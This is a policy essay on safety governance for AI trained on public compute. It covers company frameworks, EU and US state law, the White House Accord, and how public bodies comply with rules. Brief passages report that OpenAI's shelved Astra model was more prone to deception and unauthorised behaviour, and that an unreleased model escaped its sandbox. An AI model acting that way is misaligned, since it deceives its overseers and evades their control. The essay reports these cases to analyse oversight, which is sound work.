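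Much of this testing would be pointless for the public models. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a leading model of 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, over seventy times as much as the first Apertus. The Apertus team did not design its models to carry out long tasks with software tools, so testing whether they would sabotage such a task and hide the evidence would reveal little. It would be unfair to criticize the team for skipping that test.

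Other tests matter for models of any size, because even a small model can leak private records, repeat slurs or explain how to culture a pathogen. On WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, Apertus 1.5 70B scored 56.7%, almost the same as Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. EuroLLM's published evaluation includes no tests for sabotage or misuse, and the gap in capability justifies only the first omission.

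Money also accounts for part of the difference. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the extra compute needed for OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. A company can buy more chips to cover this. A research team with a fixed allocation would have to give up some of the work it had promised its funder, and its reviewers would probably not reward it for doing so.

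### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI held back a valuable model because of its own rules, which sceptics of company frameworks often say no company would do. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported the explanation given by Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, added that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this ability against unauthorised behaviour. The model had also done badly on alignment tests and was more prone to deception than earlier ones.

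This is good evidence that a private norm can constrain a company. The model was close to launch, its persistence would have appealed to paying customers, and competitors were releasing new models every few weeks. OpenAI's sacrifice was limited, though, because it released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

OpenAI had reasons besides safety for its decision. It made the announcement a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, while the industry was under pressure over the misuse of its models. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and a serious incident would have lowered the price. The decision was still real, but OpenAI might not have the same motives next time.

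Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI for the decision but objected that a private company should not be the one to make it. The objection is fair, since the people who would bear the risk had no say. But public ownership would not by itself put anyone better in charge. No outside body could veto the release of any of the four public models in the table.

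Norms also vary between companies. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its training. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, linked the pause to an unreleased model that had escaped its sandbox, the sealed-off environment where developers test models. A few days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic may have been right about its own systems, but each company decided for itself whether to slow down.

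The sandbox escape also shows a limit of testing before release. The model escaped during development, before it had a system card. On a shared public machine, the hosting entity would have to notice such an escape.

### How companies change their own rules

A company that writes its own safety framework can also change it. Anthropic did this in May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under a stricter security standard. After the change, the standard no longer covered theft by employees who had or could request access to systems that process the model weights. Anthropic listed the change in the policy's public changelog and presented it as a small adjustment, but those employees are among the people best placed to steal a model.

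OpenAI's safety requirements can depend on what its competitors do. Its April 2025 framework allows it to relax them if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

The 2026 changes are harder to classify. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed its slowdown in August to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and to early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level. The company began rewriting its framework at the same time. Sixteen days later it released Astra, having concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". The changes it announced added monitoring and isolation, so this looks more like tightening than loosening. But OpenAI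 wrote the standard, ran the tests and decided that it had met the standard while the model was waiting to go on sale. Some laws now require the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, but they let each company decide most of its content.

Public programmes can let their norms lapse too, as the NAIRR pilot did when it left out most of the ethics requirements in the original plan. A company relaxes a rule because a competitor is catching up or a launch is due, whereas a public programme is more likely to leave one out because nobody has the time or money to apply it.

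### Safety research on public machines

Public compute can also make other people's models safer by giving researchers the means to study them. It is best suited to research that needs full access to a model, which companies rarely give outsiders. The US National Science Foundation funds the National Deep Inference Fabric, a project led by Northeastern University that runs large open models on public clusters. Researchers anywhere can log in to inspect and alter what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. This resembles the hosting service that Heim and Anderljung wanted NAIRR to offer, although the weights of these models are already public.

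The Apertus team set up a similar public collection of interpretability studies and used some of the results in developing the model. In one case, researchers built a probe, a simple detector that uses a model's internal signals to predict when its output is made up. The probe worked on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B but failed on Apertus 8B. The researchers found that signals in the deeper layers of Apertus had grown about a hundredfold, and once they corrected for this, the probe worked well. The team then reconsidered part of its training method because of the finding. A user with access only to a company's API could not have found the cause.

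The UK's AI Security Institute was promised priority access to the national machines, but has said little in public about which experiments it has run on them. Its best-known work, testing companies' models before release, probably needs few public chips, because the developers can run the models on their own servers. The national machines are more useful for experiments that involve training a model from scratch.

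The institute has helped with at least one study of that kind, though not necessarily on a national machine. In 2025 its researchers and the non-profit EleutherAI trained models of 6.9 billion parameters after filtering text about dangerous biology out of the data. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach them the missing knowledge, far more than models that had only been trained to refuse. They could still use dangerous information if a user supplied it in the prompt. Training one such model on 550 billion tokens takes about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly the size of NAIRR's example award. The method is especially relevant to public programmes because, unlike refusals, it protects a model after its weights are public.

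The American national laboratories contribute knowledge that companies cannot legally obtain. Specialists from the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in 2024. The two organisations then built a filter that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, with 96% accuracy in early tests. The specialists knew which questions were dangerous, and Anthropic could apply the filter to its users' conversations without learning the secrets behind it. This work depended more on the laboratories' expertise than on their supercomputers.

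The laboratories are also working out how to use AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software or equipment, in their own research. Slides from a Genesis Mission working meeting recommend limiting an agent's independence according to the risk of the task and the evidence that the agent is reliable. An agent that searches the literature needs a log, a spending limit and a list of permitted tools. One that controls laboratory equipment also needs a fixed procedure, the fewest possible permissions, separate monitoring and a kill switch. The slides suggest recording every serious run, along with the agent's plans and any human corrections, and making red-teaming part of the evaluation.

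These are sensible controls, and the kill switch comes closer to a power to halt than anything in the public access rules. But they are only recommendations, and the mission's leaders mostly reward speed. The same slides quote its director, Darío Gil, as promising "an urgency that will feel deeply uncomfortable". According to the slides, whether a proposal wins funding will depend on "AI Advantage", which means showing that AI can achieve something older methods cannot. A laboratory scientist working under these instructions has much the same reason to hurry as an engineer at a company.

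## Which safety laws reach a public cluster

Like the EU's AI Act, American state AI safety laws put most duties on a model's developer, not on the cluster's owner or host. For example, a company that only hosts or uses other people's models is not a "frontier developer" under New York's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Work on a public cluster therefore falls outside these laws mainly when its users do, and many of those users are government laboratories and universities.

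Suppose a government laboratory, a university and a company each train the same general-purpose model and offer it to the public in Europe and the United States. Each training run uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above every compute threshold in the laws below.

| Rule | Government laboratory | University | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, if the release counts as commercial | Yes, if the release counts as commercial | Yes |
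| California's SB 53 | Not a federal one | A private one yes, a state one unclear | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | Not for academic research in New York | Yes |
| White House Accord | No | No | Six signatories only, voluntarily |

### How long a public machine needs to reach the thresholds

At 40% of top speed, JUPITER's 24,000 H100-equivalents perform about 10^19 floating-point operations (FLOP) per second. The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models start at 10^25 FLOP, which the whole machine would take about 12 days of training to reach. The American state laws start at 10^26 FLOP, which would take about four months. A project using a tenth of the machine would need ten times as long.

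| Computing power | Time to 10^23 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of JUPITER | 29 hours | 4 months | 3.3 years |
| All of JUPITER | 3 hours | 12 days | 4 months |
| A full-sized gigafactory (100,000 H100-equivalents) | 42 minutes | 3 days | 29 days |
| Colossus 2 (1,475,000 H100-equivalents) | 3 minutes | 5 hours | 2 days |

JUPITER could cross the European threshold without much disruption to its other users. To cross the American one, its operators would have to give nearly the whole machine to one team for a third of a year, which is hard to imagine when the EU and the member states each control half of its computing time. The largest awards on Frontier, at about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, are a fifth of the European threshold and a fiftieth of the American one. Apertus 1.5 70B, the Swiss public model, is at about three-quarters of the European threshold.

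Planned machines will change this. Solstice, the 100,000-chip system announced for Argonne, could reach 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks. Private developers are moving faster. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models exceed that level today, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

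Some of the riskiest work on public machines would fall outside these laws, however much compute it used. The American laws cover only a "foundation model", which must be trained on broad data, produce general outputs and have many possible uses. The AI Act's model duties apply only to models with "significant generality". A model trained only on virus genomes, like the one Argonne built in 2022, would probably not meet either definition.

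### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act has two levels of duty for general-purpose models. The first applies to every provider, which must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat training compute above 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model that generates text, or images or video from text, is general-purpose. A single award of about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP on MareNostrum 5 under the 2024 call would have exceeded that threshold.

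The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the weights. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order it to withdraw a model.

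A public body gets no general exemption, because the Act's definition of a provider includes a "public authority". The exclusions depend on the model's purpose, and companies can use them too.

The first exclusion covers AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever kind of organisation builds or uses them. A defence ministry and its contractor would both qualify. A system that also has civilian users is still covered by the Act. At a gigafactory, the Act could therefore apply to a hospital's developers but not to defence researchers using neighbouring chips.

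The second covers AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A university could train a model with 10^26 FLOP on a public machine, use it only for its own experiments and have no obligations to the Commission. The Act also leaves out research and testing before a model goes on the market. This protects ordinary science from paperwork, but a research model can be as capable as a commercial one and just as useful to a thief.

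Publishing the model makes the answer less certain. Under the Act, putting a model on the market means supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. A company that gives away weights to attract customers is clearly engaged in commercial activity. A university that posts weights so other scientists can check a result may not be, and one that hopes start-ups will build products on them falls somewhere between the two. The Apertus team chose to prepare the documents the Act requires, which is the safer course for a model that anybody may use commercially.

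The European Commission may soon have to apply the stricter duties to a project it sponsored. The winner of its Frontier AI Grand Challenge could need about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train its model, more than twice the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. Open models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties only below that threshold, so the developer would have to meet all of them.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the threshold. According to the Act's preamble, developers can know this before training ends because they allocate the compute in advance. On a public cluster, the allocation office knows at least as early, but the Act does not require it to tell anyone. A simple addition to the terms of access would create that requirement.

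Under the Commission's guidelines, teams that adapt someone else's model also become providers if they use more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If they cannot determine or estimate that amount for a systemic-risk model, the cut-off is a third of 10^25 FLOP, which JUPITER could perform in four days. Most fine-tuning on public machines uses far less compute.

### California, New York and Illinois

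California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a "person" who trains a foundation model with more than 10^26 FLOP. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted law in a database of AI legislation, shows that this law too has two levels of duty. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a model when releasing it, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

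The heavier duties fall on a "large" frontier developer, one that together with its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. It must publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. It must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. This last duty covers powerful models used only internally, which the AI Act can miss because of its research exclusion.

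Only large developers face the law's civil penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. A small non-profit that got enough public compute to cross the threshold would have duties under the law but would not face these penalties for ignoring them. Its safety staff could still sue if it punished them for reporting a danger.

SB 53 has no exemption for universities. Stanford, a private university that takes in several billion dollars a year, mostly from sources unrelated to AI, would probably count as a large frontier developer if it trained a big enough model. It is less clear whether the law covers the University of California, because it applies to a "person" and never defines the word. California's courts usually assume that general words exclude government bodies when including them would interfere with the state's powers. In 2006, the state's supreme court held that public school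 districts were not "persons" under a law against defrauding the government. A court could treat a state university the same way, or it could decide that requiring one to publish a safety report doesn't interfere with the state's powers.

New York's law is much clearer on this point. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, which Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes as close to California's law. The codified version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same compute and revenue thresholds as SB 53 but allows only 72 hours to report an incident, and repeat violations carry penalties of up to $3 million each.

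New York's safety law for frontier AI defines "person" with a list that ends in "any other nongovernmental organization", according to the bill text from the New York State Senate. That wording leaves out government laboratories. A separate section exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state, to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a consortium of research institutions that runs a shared public cluster in Buffalo with state money.

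The exemption probably makes little difference for now, since Empire AI's first machines were far too small to reach 10^26 FLOP. The law's compute threshold already excludes nearly all academics, so the exemption would matter only if a university or Empire AI trained a model as large as a leading company's. Legislators may still have added the exemption simply to spare academics a burden designed for very large companies.

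The exemption also produces odd results. Columbia, in New York City, could train a frontier model for academic research without any duties under the Act, but Stanford would have to comply if it offered an identical model to New Yorkers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* points out that SB 53 has no such carve-out. A start-up that trained on Empire AI's machines would still be a frontier developer, because the exemption names the consortium, not its users.

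Illinois passed a similar law on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that large frontier developers will need a yearly independent audit from 2028, which neither California nor New York requires. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates final passage, used New York's definition of "person". If the final law kept that wording, Illinois would require audits of companies but not of a state laboratory with the same model.

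The three laws work through disclosure and penalties, and none lets an official halt a training run because the model looks dangerous. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general announced a team to enforce the act in November and that large developers must register by 1 January.

### Why states can seldom regulate a national laboratory

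A state AI law would probably not bind a national laboratory, even if it explicitly included the federal government. The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, and since *McCulloch v. Maryland* in 1819 the Supreme Court has held that states therefore may not tax or control federal operations. A state can regulate a federal facility directly only if Congress has clearly agreed.

Courts interpret that consent narrowly. In the 1970s Kentucky required operators of major air pollution sources to get a state permit. Several federal installations, including army bases and a uranium plant, refused. Congress had told federal facilities to comply with state air pollution requirements, but in *Hancock v. Train* (1976) the Supreme Court held that Congress had not clearly told them to get permits. Kentucky could still limit the facilities' pollution, but it could not use permits, its main tool for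 enforcing those limits. The next year Congress amended the Clean Air Act to make federal facilities follow state procedures too.

States can fine a federal agency only if Congress has specifically consented to fines. In 1992 the Supreme Court decided that Ohio could not fine the Energy Department for past breaches of water pollution and hazardous waste laws at a uranium plant. Congress changed the hazardous waste law within months to allow such fines.

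The protection still applies when a contractor runs the laboratory. In *Goodyear Atomic Corp. v. Miller* (1988), the Court said that a federally owned plant doing federal work was shielded from direct state regulation even under private management, unless Congress clearly allowed it. Congress had allowed the workers' compensation rule at issue, so Ohio won. Lawrence Livermore in California and Argonne in Illinois each have a private operator that might look like a "person" under state law, but the Energy Department owns both sites and the work is federal.

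Congress has not given this consent for AI safety, so California could not make Livermore publish a safety framework for a model the lab trained for the government. A company that used Solstice to train its own commercial product would have a much weaker claim to protection, because the state would be regulating the company's product. Using chips in a national laboratory would not make that product a federal function.

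The state laws also make exceptions for the federal government. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer, so the Energy Department could in principle write contract terms that displace part of it. California and New York both exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definitions of catastrophic risk. That exclusion depends on the activity rather than on who owns the cluster, so it would also apply on a private one.

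European governments have no comparable immunity from the AI Act, because EU law binds member states and their public bodies. The Act does leave some matters, such as national security, to the member states.

### The White House Accord

The federal government has no general safety statute for frontier AI. Its best-known safety measure is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (the owner of xAI). "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control over frontier models. The company monitors each model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board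 committee receives reports from all three.

In December the companies agreed on dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold the first board review by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

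The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, though the text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. A separate executive order set up another voluntary scheme for frontier models. According to Crowell & Moring, the order lets the director of the National Security Agency decide how much compute brings a model under that scheme.

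The accord applies only to its named signatories, which include no public laboratories or universities. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the largest owners of AI compute, have not signed it either. OpenAI promised under the accord to hire an auditor, but Argonne, a public laboratory, could train the same model without having made that promise.

The president could close the gap more easily for the laboratories than for companies. He had to negotiate with the companies, but he can direct the Energy Department to apply the same controls at its laboratories, and the department can write those controls into its contracts with the organisations that run the laboratories. The four layers would need some adapting, since a laboratory answers to a department as well as to its contractor's board. The November 2025 order that launched the Genesis Mission could have imposed such controls, but its safeguards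 concerned access, vetting and security.

### Duties that follow federal money

Some American safety rules in medicine and biology bind universities that take federal money but not companies that pay for their own research.

The rules on human subjects came after a public scandal. In 1972 a journalist revealed that the US Public Health Service had left hundreds of Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, untreated for syphilis for decades to study the disease. Congress passed a law on research ethics two years later, and in 1991 most of the federal agencies that fund research adopted a shared regulation, the Common Rule. It covers human-subjects research that these agencies conduct or support.

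An institution that wants the money must give the government a written assurance that it will comply. It then sends each non-exempt study to an institutional review board of at least five people, including one who is not a scientist and one with no other tie to the institution. The board weighs the risks and checks that volunteers will give informed consent. It can demand changes, refuse approval, or suspend a study that has already started.

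The penalty can affect far more than the study that went wrong. In 2001 a healthy volunteer, Ellen Roche, died in an asthma experiment at Johns Hopkins University. Federal officials suspended nearly all of the university's federally funded research on people for several days and made it review its studies again. Few administrators would risk a suspension like that by letting a researcher skip required paperwork.

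The Common Rule does not cover research that a company funds itself, although the Food and Drug Administration has similar requirements for trials of drugs and medical devices. The best-known example of this gap is an experiment Facebook published with Cornell University researchers in 2014, in which the company changed what nearly 690,000 users saw in their news feeds to find out whether it affected their moods. Cornell's board decided it did not need to review the experiment because Facebook had run it, and the journal that published the results acknowledged that a private company had no duty to follow the Common Rule. Maryland law applies the federal standards to all research on people in the state, whoever pays for it.

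The American guidelines on recombinant DNA (genetic material joined together from different sources) can apply to privately funded research. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, first issued them in 1976, after biologists had paused some experiments to discuss the dangers. If an institution gets any NIH support for recombinant DNA research, the guidelines apply to all such research there, whoever funds it.

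NIH sorts experiments by hazard before they begin. The safest are exempt, most others need approval from, or registration with, a local biosafety committee, and a few also need approval from NIH. The committee must include at least two people from outside the institution who represent the surrounding community. Laboratories use one of four levels of physical containment, with stricter levels for more dangerous organisms. An institution that breaks the guidelines can lose NIH funding for all its recombinant DNA work.

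NIH encourages companies it doesn't fund to follow its guidelines, but the guidelines give it no way to punish those that don't. Some places have required compliance. Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines law for every laboratory in the city, and the biotechnology industry grew there anyway. The federal government still sees private research as a gap in oversight. A May 2025 executive order on dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more harmful or contagious, directed officials to plan how to oversee work without federal funding and to propose legislation if they lacked the authority.

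### What an equivalent for compute would need

A compute programme could copy much of this without a new law, because it already decides who gets computing time and on what terms. A rule limited to the funded project would be easy to avoid, since a team could do its harmless work on the public machine and rent a private cluster for the rest. Under the NIH approach, a university that accepted a public allocation would agree to review all its large training runs, wherever they took place.

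The rule would also need to specify which projects to review. A threshold of 10^23 FLOP would exempt the NAIRR example award, at about 2 × 10^22, and most other academic work. It would also miss small biological models, so the programme would need a list of sensitive fields, similar to NIH's list of hazardous organisms. Biologists usually know which virus they are working with before an experiment begins, but a model's capabilities may not be clear until training is under way, so a compute committee would have to review checkpoints during the run as well.

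The committee's instructions matter as much as its powers. Under the Common Rule, review boards are not supposed to count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy. Boards therefore protect the volunteers in a study and largely ignore everyone else. Almost all the risk from dangerous models falls on everyone else, so a programme that copied the Common Rule's criteria would review the wrong risks. It would do better to take its criteria from the Stanford panel, which read statements about risks to society, and its power to stop work from the review boards.

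Difficult cases would need a national body with its own testers, because a local committee might see only one worrying model in ten years. The programme would also need a penalty that university leaders feared. Suspending every allocation at an institution would probably work, since many research groups would lose their computing time at once and complain.

The same threat would hardly worry a frontier company. All of JUPITER would have added only about 1.4% to the computing power available to OpenAI at the end of 2025, and a company that disliked the conditions could turn down the computing time. A funding rule for compute would therefore bind the developers furthest from the frontier but not those at it, the reverse of New York's law. Governments have more influence over the leading companies as customers for their models and as suppliers of sites and power, and could attach similar conditions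 to those deals. To cover a company that wanted none of these deals, a legislature would have to apply the funder's rules to everyone, as Maryland and Cambridge did.

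## Do public bodies obey safety rules as well as firms do?

Even if a safety law covers a public cluster, the operator has to obey it and somebody has to enforce it. AI laws are too new to have a useful record of violations, so the best evidence comes from older industries where governments and companies do the same work under the same rules. Public bodies in those industries seem to break the rules slightly more often than companies. But the worst failures happened where a public body had no outside regulator.

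### Power plants, hospitals and water utilities

American clean air and drinking water laws apply to cities and federal agencies as well as to companies. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) compares public and private owners under these laws. Its air pollution data cover 3,102 power plants, 11% of them public, and 1,009 hospitals, 18% of them public, from 2000 to 2011. Its water data cover 4,277 utilities, 89% of them public, that each served at least 10,000 people, from 2010 to 2013.

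The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) supplied the records of violations and penalties. Konisky and Teodoro estimated how much public ownership changed a facility's chance of a violation in a given year, after adjusting for its size, past violations, recent enforcement, and local poverty and unemployment. They also adjusted for the state, because states do much of the enforcement and some are stricter than others.

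| Outcome | Average for all facilities | Difference if publicly owned |
|---|---|---|
| Power plant or hospital breaks clean air rules during the year | 11% | +1 percentage point |
| Power plant or hospital becomes a "high-priority" violator | 5% | +1 percentage point |
| Health violations per water utility per year | 0.15 | +0.02 |
| Monitoring violations per water utility per year | 0.69 | +0.18 |

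All four differences are statistically significant but small. A public water utility would commit one extra health violation about every fifty years, and one extra monitoring violation every five or six years. Monitoring violations are failures to take samples on time, analyse them properly or report the results. Konisky and Teodoro think these are the better test of management, since a utility can exceed a health limit just because its river is dirty.

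Regulators were also more lenient with public owners. A public power plant or hospital that broke clean air rules was about 20% less likely to be fined than a private one. Public violators were slightly less likely to face other sanctions too, but those differences could be due to chance.

When Konisky and Teodoro widened the air pollution data to every type of large facility, the gap between public and private owners was no longer significant. Most of the public facilities were local, and only 15 of the power plants and 49 of the hospitals were federal, so the typical public owner in the data was a city rather than a national laboratory. Public plants may also be older or less well funded in ways the data do not record. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky warned against drawing simplistic conclusions.

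### Why a public owner might comply less

Konisky and Teodoro's explanation starts from the usual theory of deterrence, in which an owner obeys a rule if obeying is cheaper than breaking it:

cost of equipment + cost of raising the money < (chance of a penalty × size of penalty) + other losses

They argue that the equipment costs the same for everyone, but a public body has more trouble raising the money. A company can usually pass the cost on to its customers if its competitors face the same cost. A public manager has to persuade politicians to raise a tax or a water bill. Foroughi, Hamisheh Bahar and Ng (2024) found a pattern among American power companies that fits this account. After the EPA identified violations, the companies invested in cleaner equipment, and their revenue and electricity prices rose.

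A public body is also less likely to be penalised and has fewer customers or investors to lose. Suppose, using invented figures, that a filter costs $1 million and the fine for not having one is $2 million. A company would spend another $100,000 raising the money, so the filter would cost it $1.1 million. Without the filter, it would have a 50% chance of a fine and lose $300,000 of business, an expected cost of $1.3 million, so it buys the filter. For a city, the political effort of funding the filter is equivalent to $400,000, which brings the total to $1.4 million. Without the filter, it would have a 40% chance of a fine and $100,000 of other losses, an expected cost of $0.9 million, so it doesn't buy one. The two can therefore behave differently even if they care equally about clean water.

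A regulator could raise the fine, but a fine on a city takes money from the residents the rule is supposed to protect. A regulator can rarely close a facility that people depend on, and as Konisky and Teodoro point out, the EPA could hardly shut down the US Navy.

Public bodies also have political allies who can change the rules. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, lost in court when it tried to finish the Tellico Dam in the habitat of an endangered fish. Congress then exempted the dam. The exemption fitted a 1977 prediction by the political scientists James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal that public agencies would turn to courts and legislatures for relief far more readily than companies would. They suggested that people who want more regulation may do better to leave the day-to-day work in private hands.

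The TVA also had a long fight with the EPA over coal plants. In 1999 the EPA issued an administrative order against the TVA and notices of violation to several private power companies, which the government also sued. A federal appeals court decided in 2003 that such orders had no legal force, and the TVA did not settle until 2011. But private companies can be just as slow to settle. Duke Energy settled a similar case in 2015.

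### Evidence that enforcement works on public bodies

Later research casts some doubt on the idea that penalties have little effect on public owners. The University of Kansas's *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ* summarises work on water pollution by the economists Dietrich Earnhart and Sarah Jacobson, who followed 728 private and 1,787 government-owned facilities in six states from 1997 to 2016. Government-owned facilities committed fewer violations after regulators took action against them, but the economists found no significant effect at private facilities.

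Most of the government-owned facilities were municipal sewage works, which exceeded pollution limits more often than private facilities. Regulators also took action against them more often, whereas Konisky and Teodoro found that regulators were more lenient with public facilities. The other public facilities, such as hospitals and power plants, exceeded the limits less often than private ones, even though regulators paid them less attention. A sewage works cannot control what arrives through its pipes, so its violations may have less to do with who owns it.

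The two studies also had different findings on paperwork. Public drinking water utilities missed more tests and reports than private ones, but municipal sewage works were more diligent than private facilities about reporting their own violations. This matters for AI because laws such as California's SB 53 depend heavily on developers' reports about themselves. The studies do not support a strong claim that either kind of owner is more law-abiding, but they suggest that a public body can respond well to enforcement when a regulator is willing to act.

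### The Atomic Energy Commission and the weapons sites

The American nuclear programme is a closer parallel to a national AI cluster because it involved secret work of great importance to the state. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to take over the wartime weapons laboratories. From 1954 the AEC also had to promote commercial nuclear power and regulate its safety.

These two jobs conflicted. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) history of the period, critics in the 1960s thought the AEC's rules were too weak on radiation, reactor safety, plant location and the environment. By 1974 even supporters of nuclear power wanted separate agencies to promote and regulate it.

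*Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), an official history, describes how Congress broke up the AEC. President Ford signed the law in October 1974, and two new agencies replaced the AEC the following January. The NRC took over regulating commercial reactors. The other agency took over the laboratories and weapons plants, and became part of the Energy Department in 1977.

Commercial reactors now had a regulator that did not promote them, but the weapons plants did not. The Energy Department wrote their safety rules, hired the contractors that ran them and inspected the results. GAO's *Clear Strategy on External Regulation Needed for Worker and Nuclear Facility Safety* (1998), a report by Congress's auditors, traces the plants' exemption from outside safety regulation to national security concerns in 1946, when the government had a monopoly on nuclear science.

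According to GAO, the Department of Energy and its predecessors paid little attention to the environmental effects of their work until a 1984 lawsuit made the department subject to the federal law on hazardous waste. By then the weapons sites had released radioactive and toxic material that would take decades and billions of dollars to clean up. GAO's *Safety and Health Oversight at DOE Defense Nuclear Facilities* (1994) reports many cases in which weapons production had taken priority over safety, and department officials agreed that this had happened.

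In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent body that reviews the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons sites and makes recommendations. The department must respond to its recommendations, but the board cannot issue orders or fines. In 1989 the department's own inspectors found serious problems with workplace safety. That year the FBI also raided Rocky Flats, a weapons plant in Colorado. Its contractor, Rockwell, pleaded guilty to environmental crimes in 1992 and paid $18.5 million, but the department, which owned the plant, faced no charges.

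In 1992 Congress also let states fine federal sites under hazardous waste law, but the department continued to regulate nuclear and worker safety at its own sites.

### Why the department still regulates itself

The department came close to giving up this power in the 1990s. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary announced in 1993 that she would seek outside regulation of worker safety. A 1994 bill would have required NRC licences for the department's new nuclear facilities. In 1995 an advisory committee recommended outside regulation of almost every aspect of nuclear safety. It found that officials had used secrecy to avoid public scrutiny, and that the contamination was "clear evidence that self-regulation has failed".

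In 1996 the department accepted a plan to end self-regulation within ten years and promised to send Congress a bill, but it never sent one. The next Secretary, Federico Peña, chose to run trials in which the NRC and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) would simulate inspections. His successor, Bill Richardson, abandoned outside regulation in 1999 because of its cost. GAO's *Department of Energy* (1999) noted that his decision conflicted with the results of the trials.

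The best case against outside regulation came from DiNunno (1995), a member of both the safety board and the 1995 committee. In *Statement by Joseph J. DiNunno*, he accepted that in principle the department no longer had a reason to regulate most of its own nuclear work. But he argued that most of the contamination dated from before 1980, and that environmental laws had since put much of the department's work under outside control. He said some sites already had too many regulators with overlapping roles, and nobody had shown that another regulator would make them safer than a good internal programme watched by the safety board. He also argued that public proceedings could interfere with weapons work.

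The cost of external regulation was also uncertain. Rezendes (1998), in *Clear Strategy on External Regulation Needed for Worker and Nuclear Facility Safety*, told Congress that the NRC had estimated in 1995 that it would need 1,100 to 1,600 more staff to regulate the whole department, at $150–200 million a year. After the first trial, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, the NRC thought it could regulate that site with a fifth of one person's time. The estimates differ so much because the trials left out reactors, weapons plants and heavily contaminated sites. The department had picked the trial sites partly because their contractors were willing, and Berkeley's managers expected to do well.

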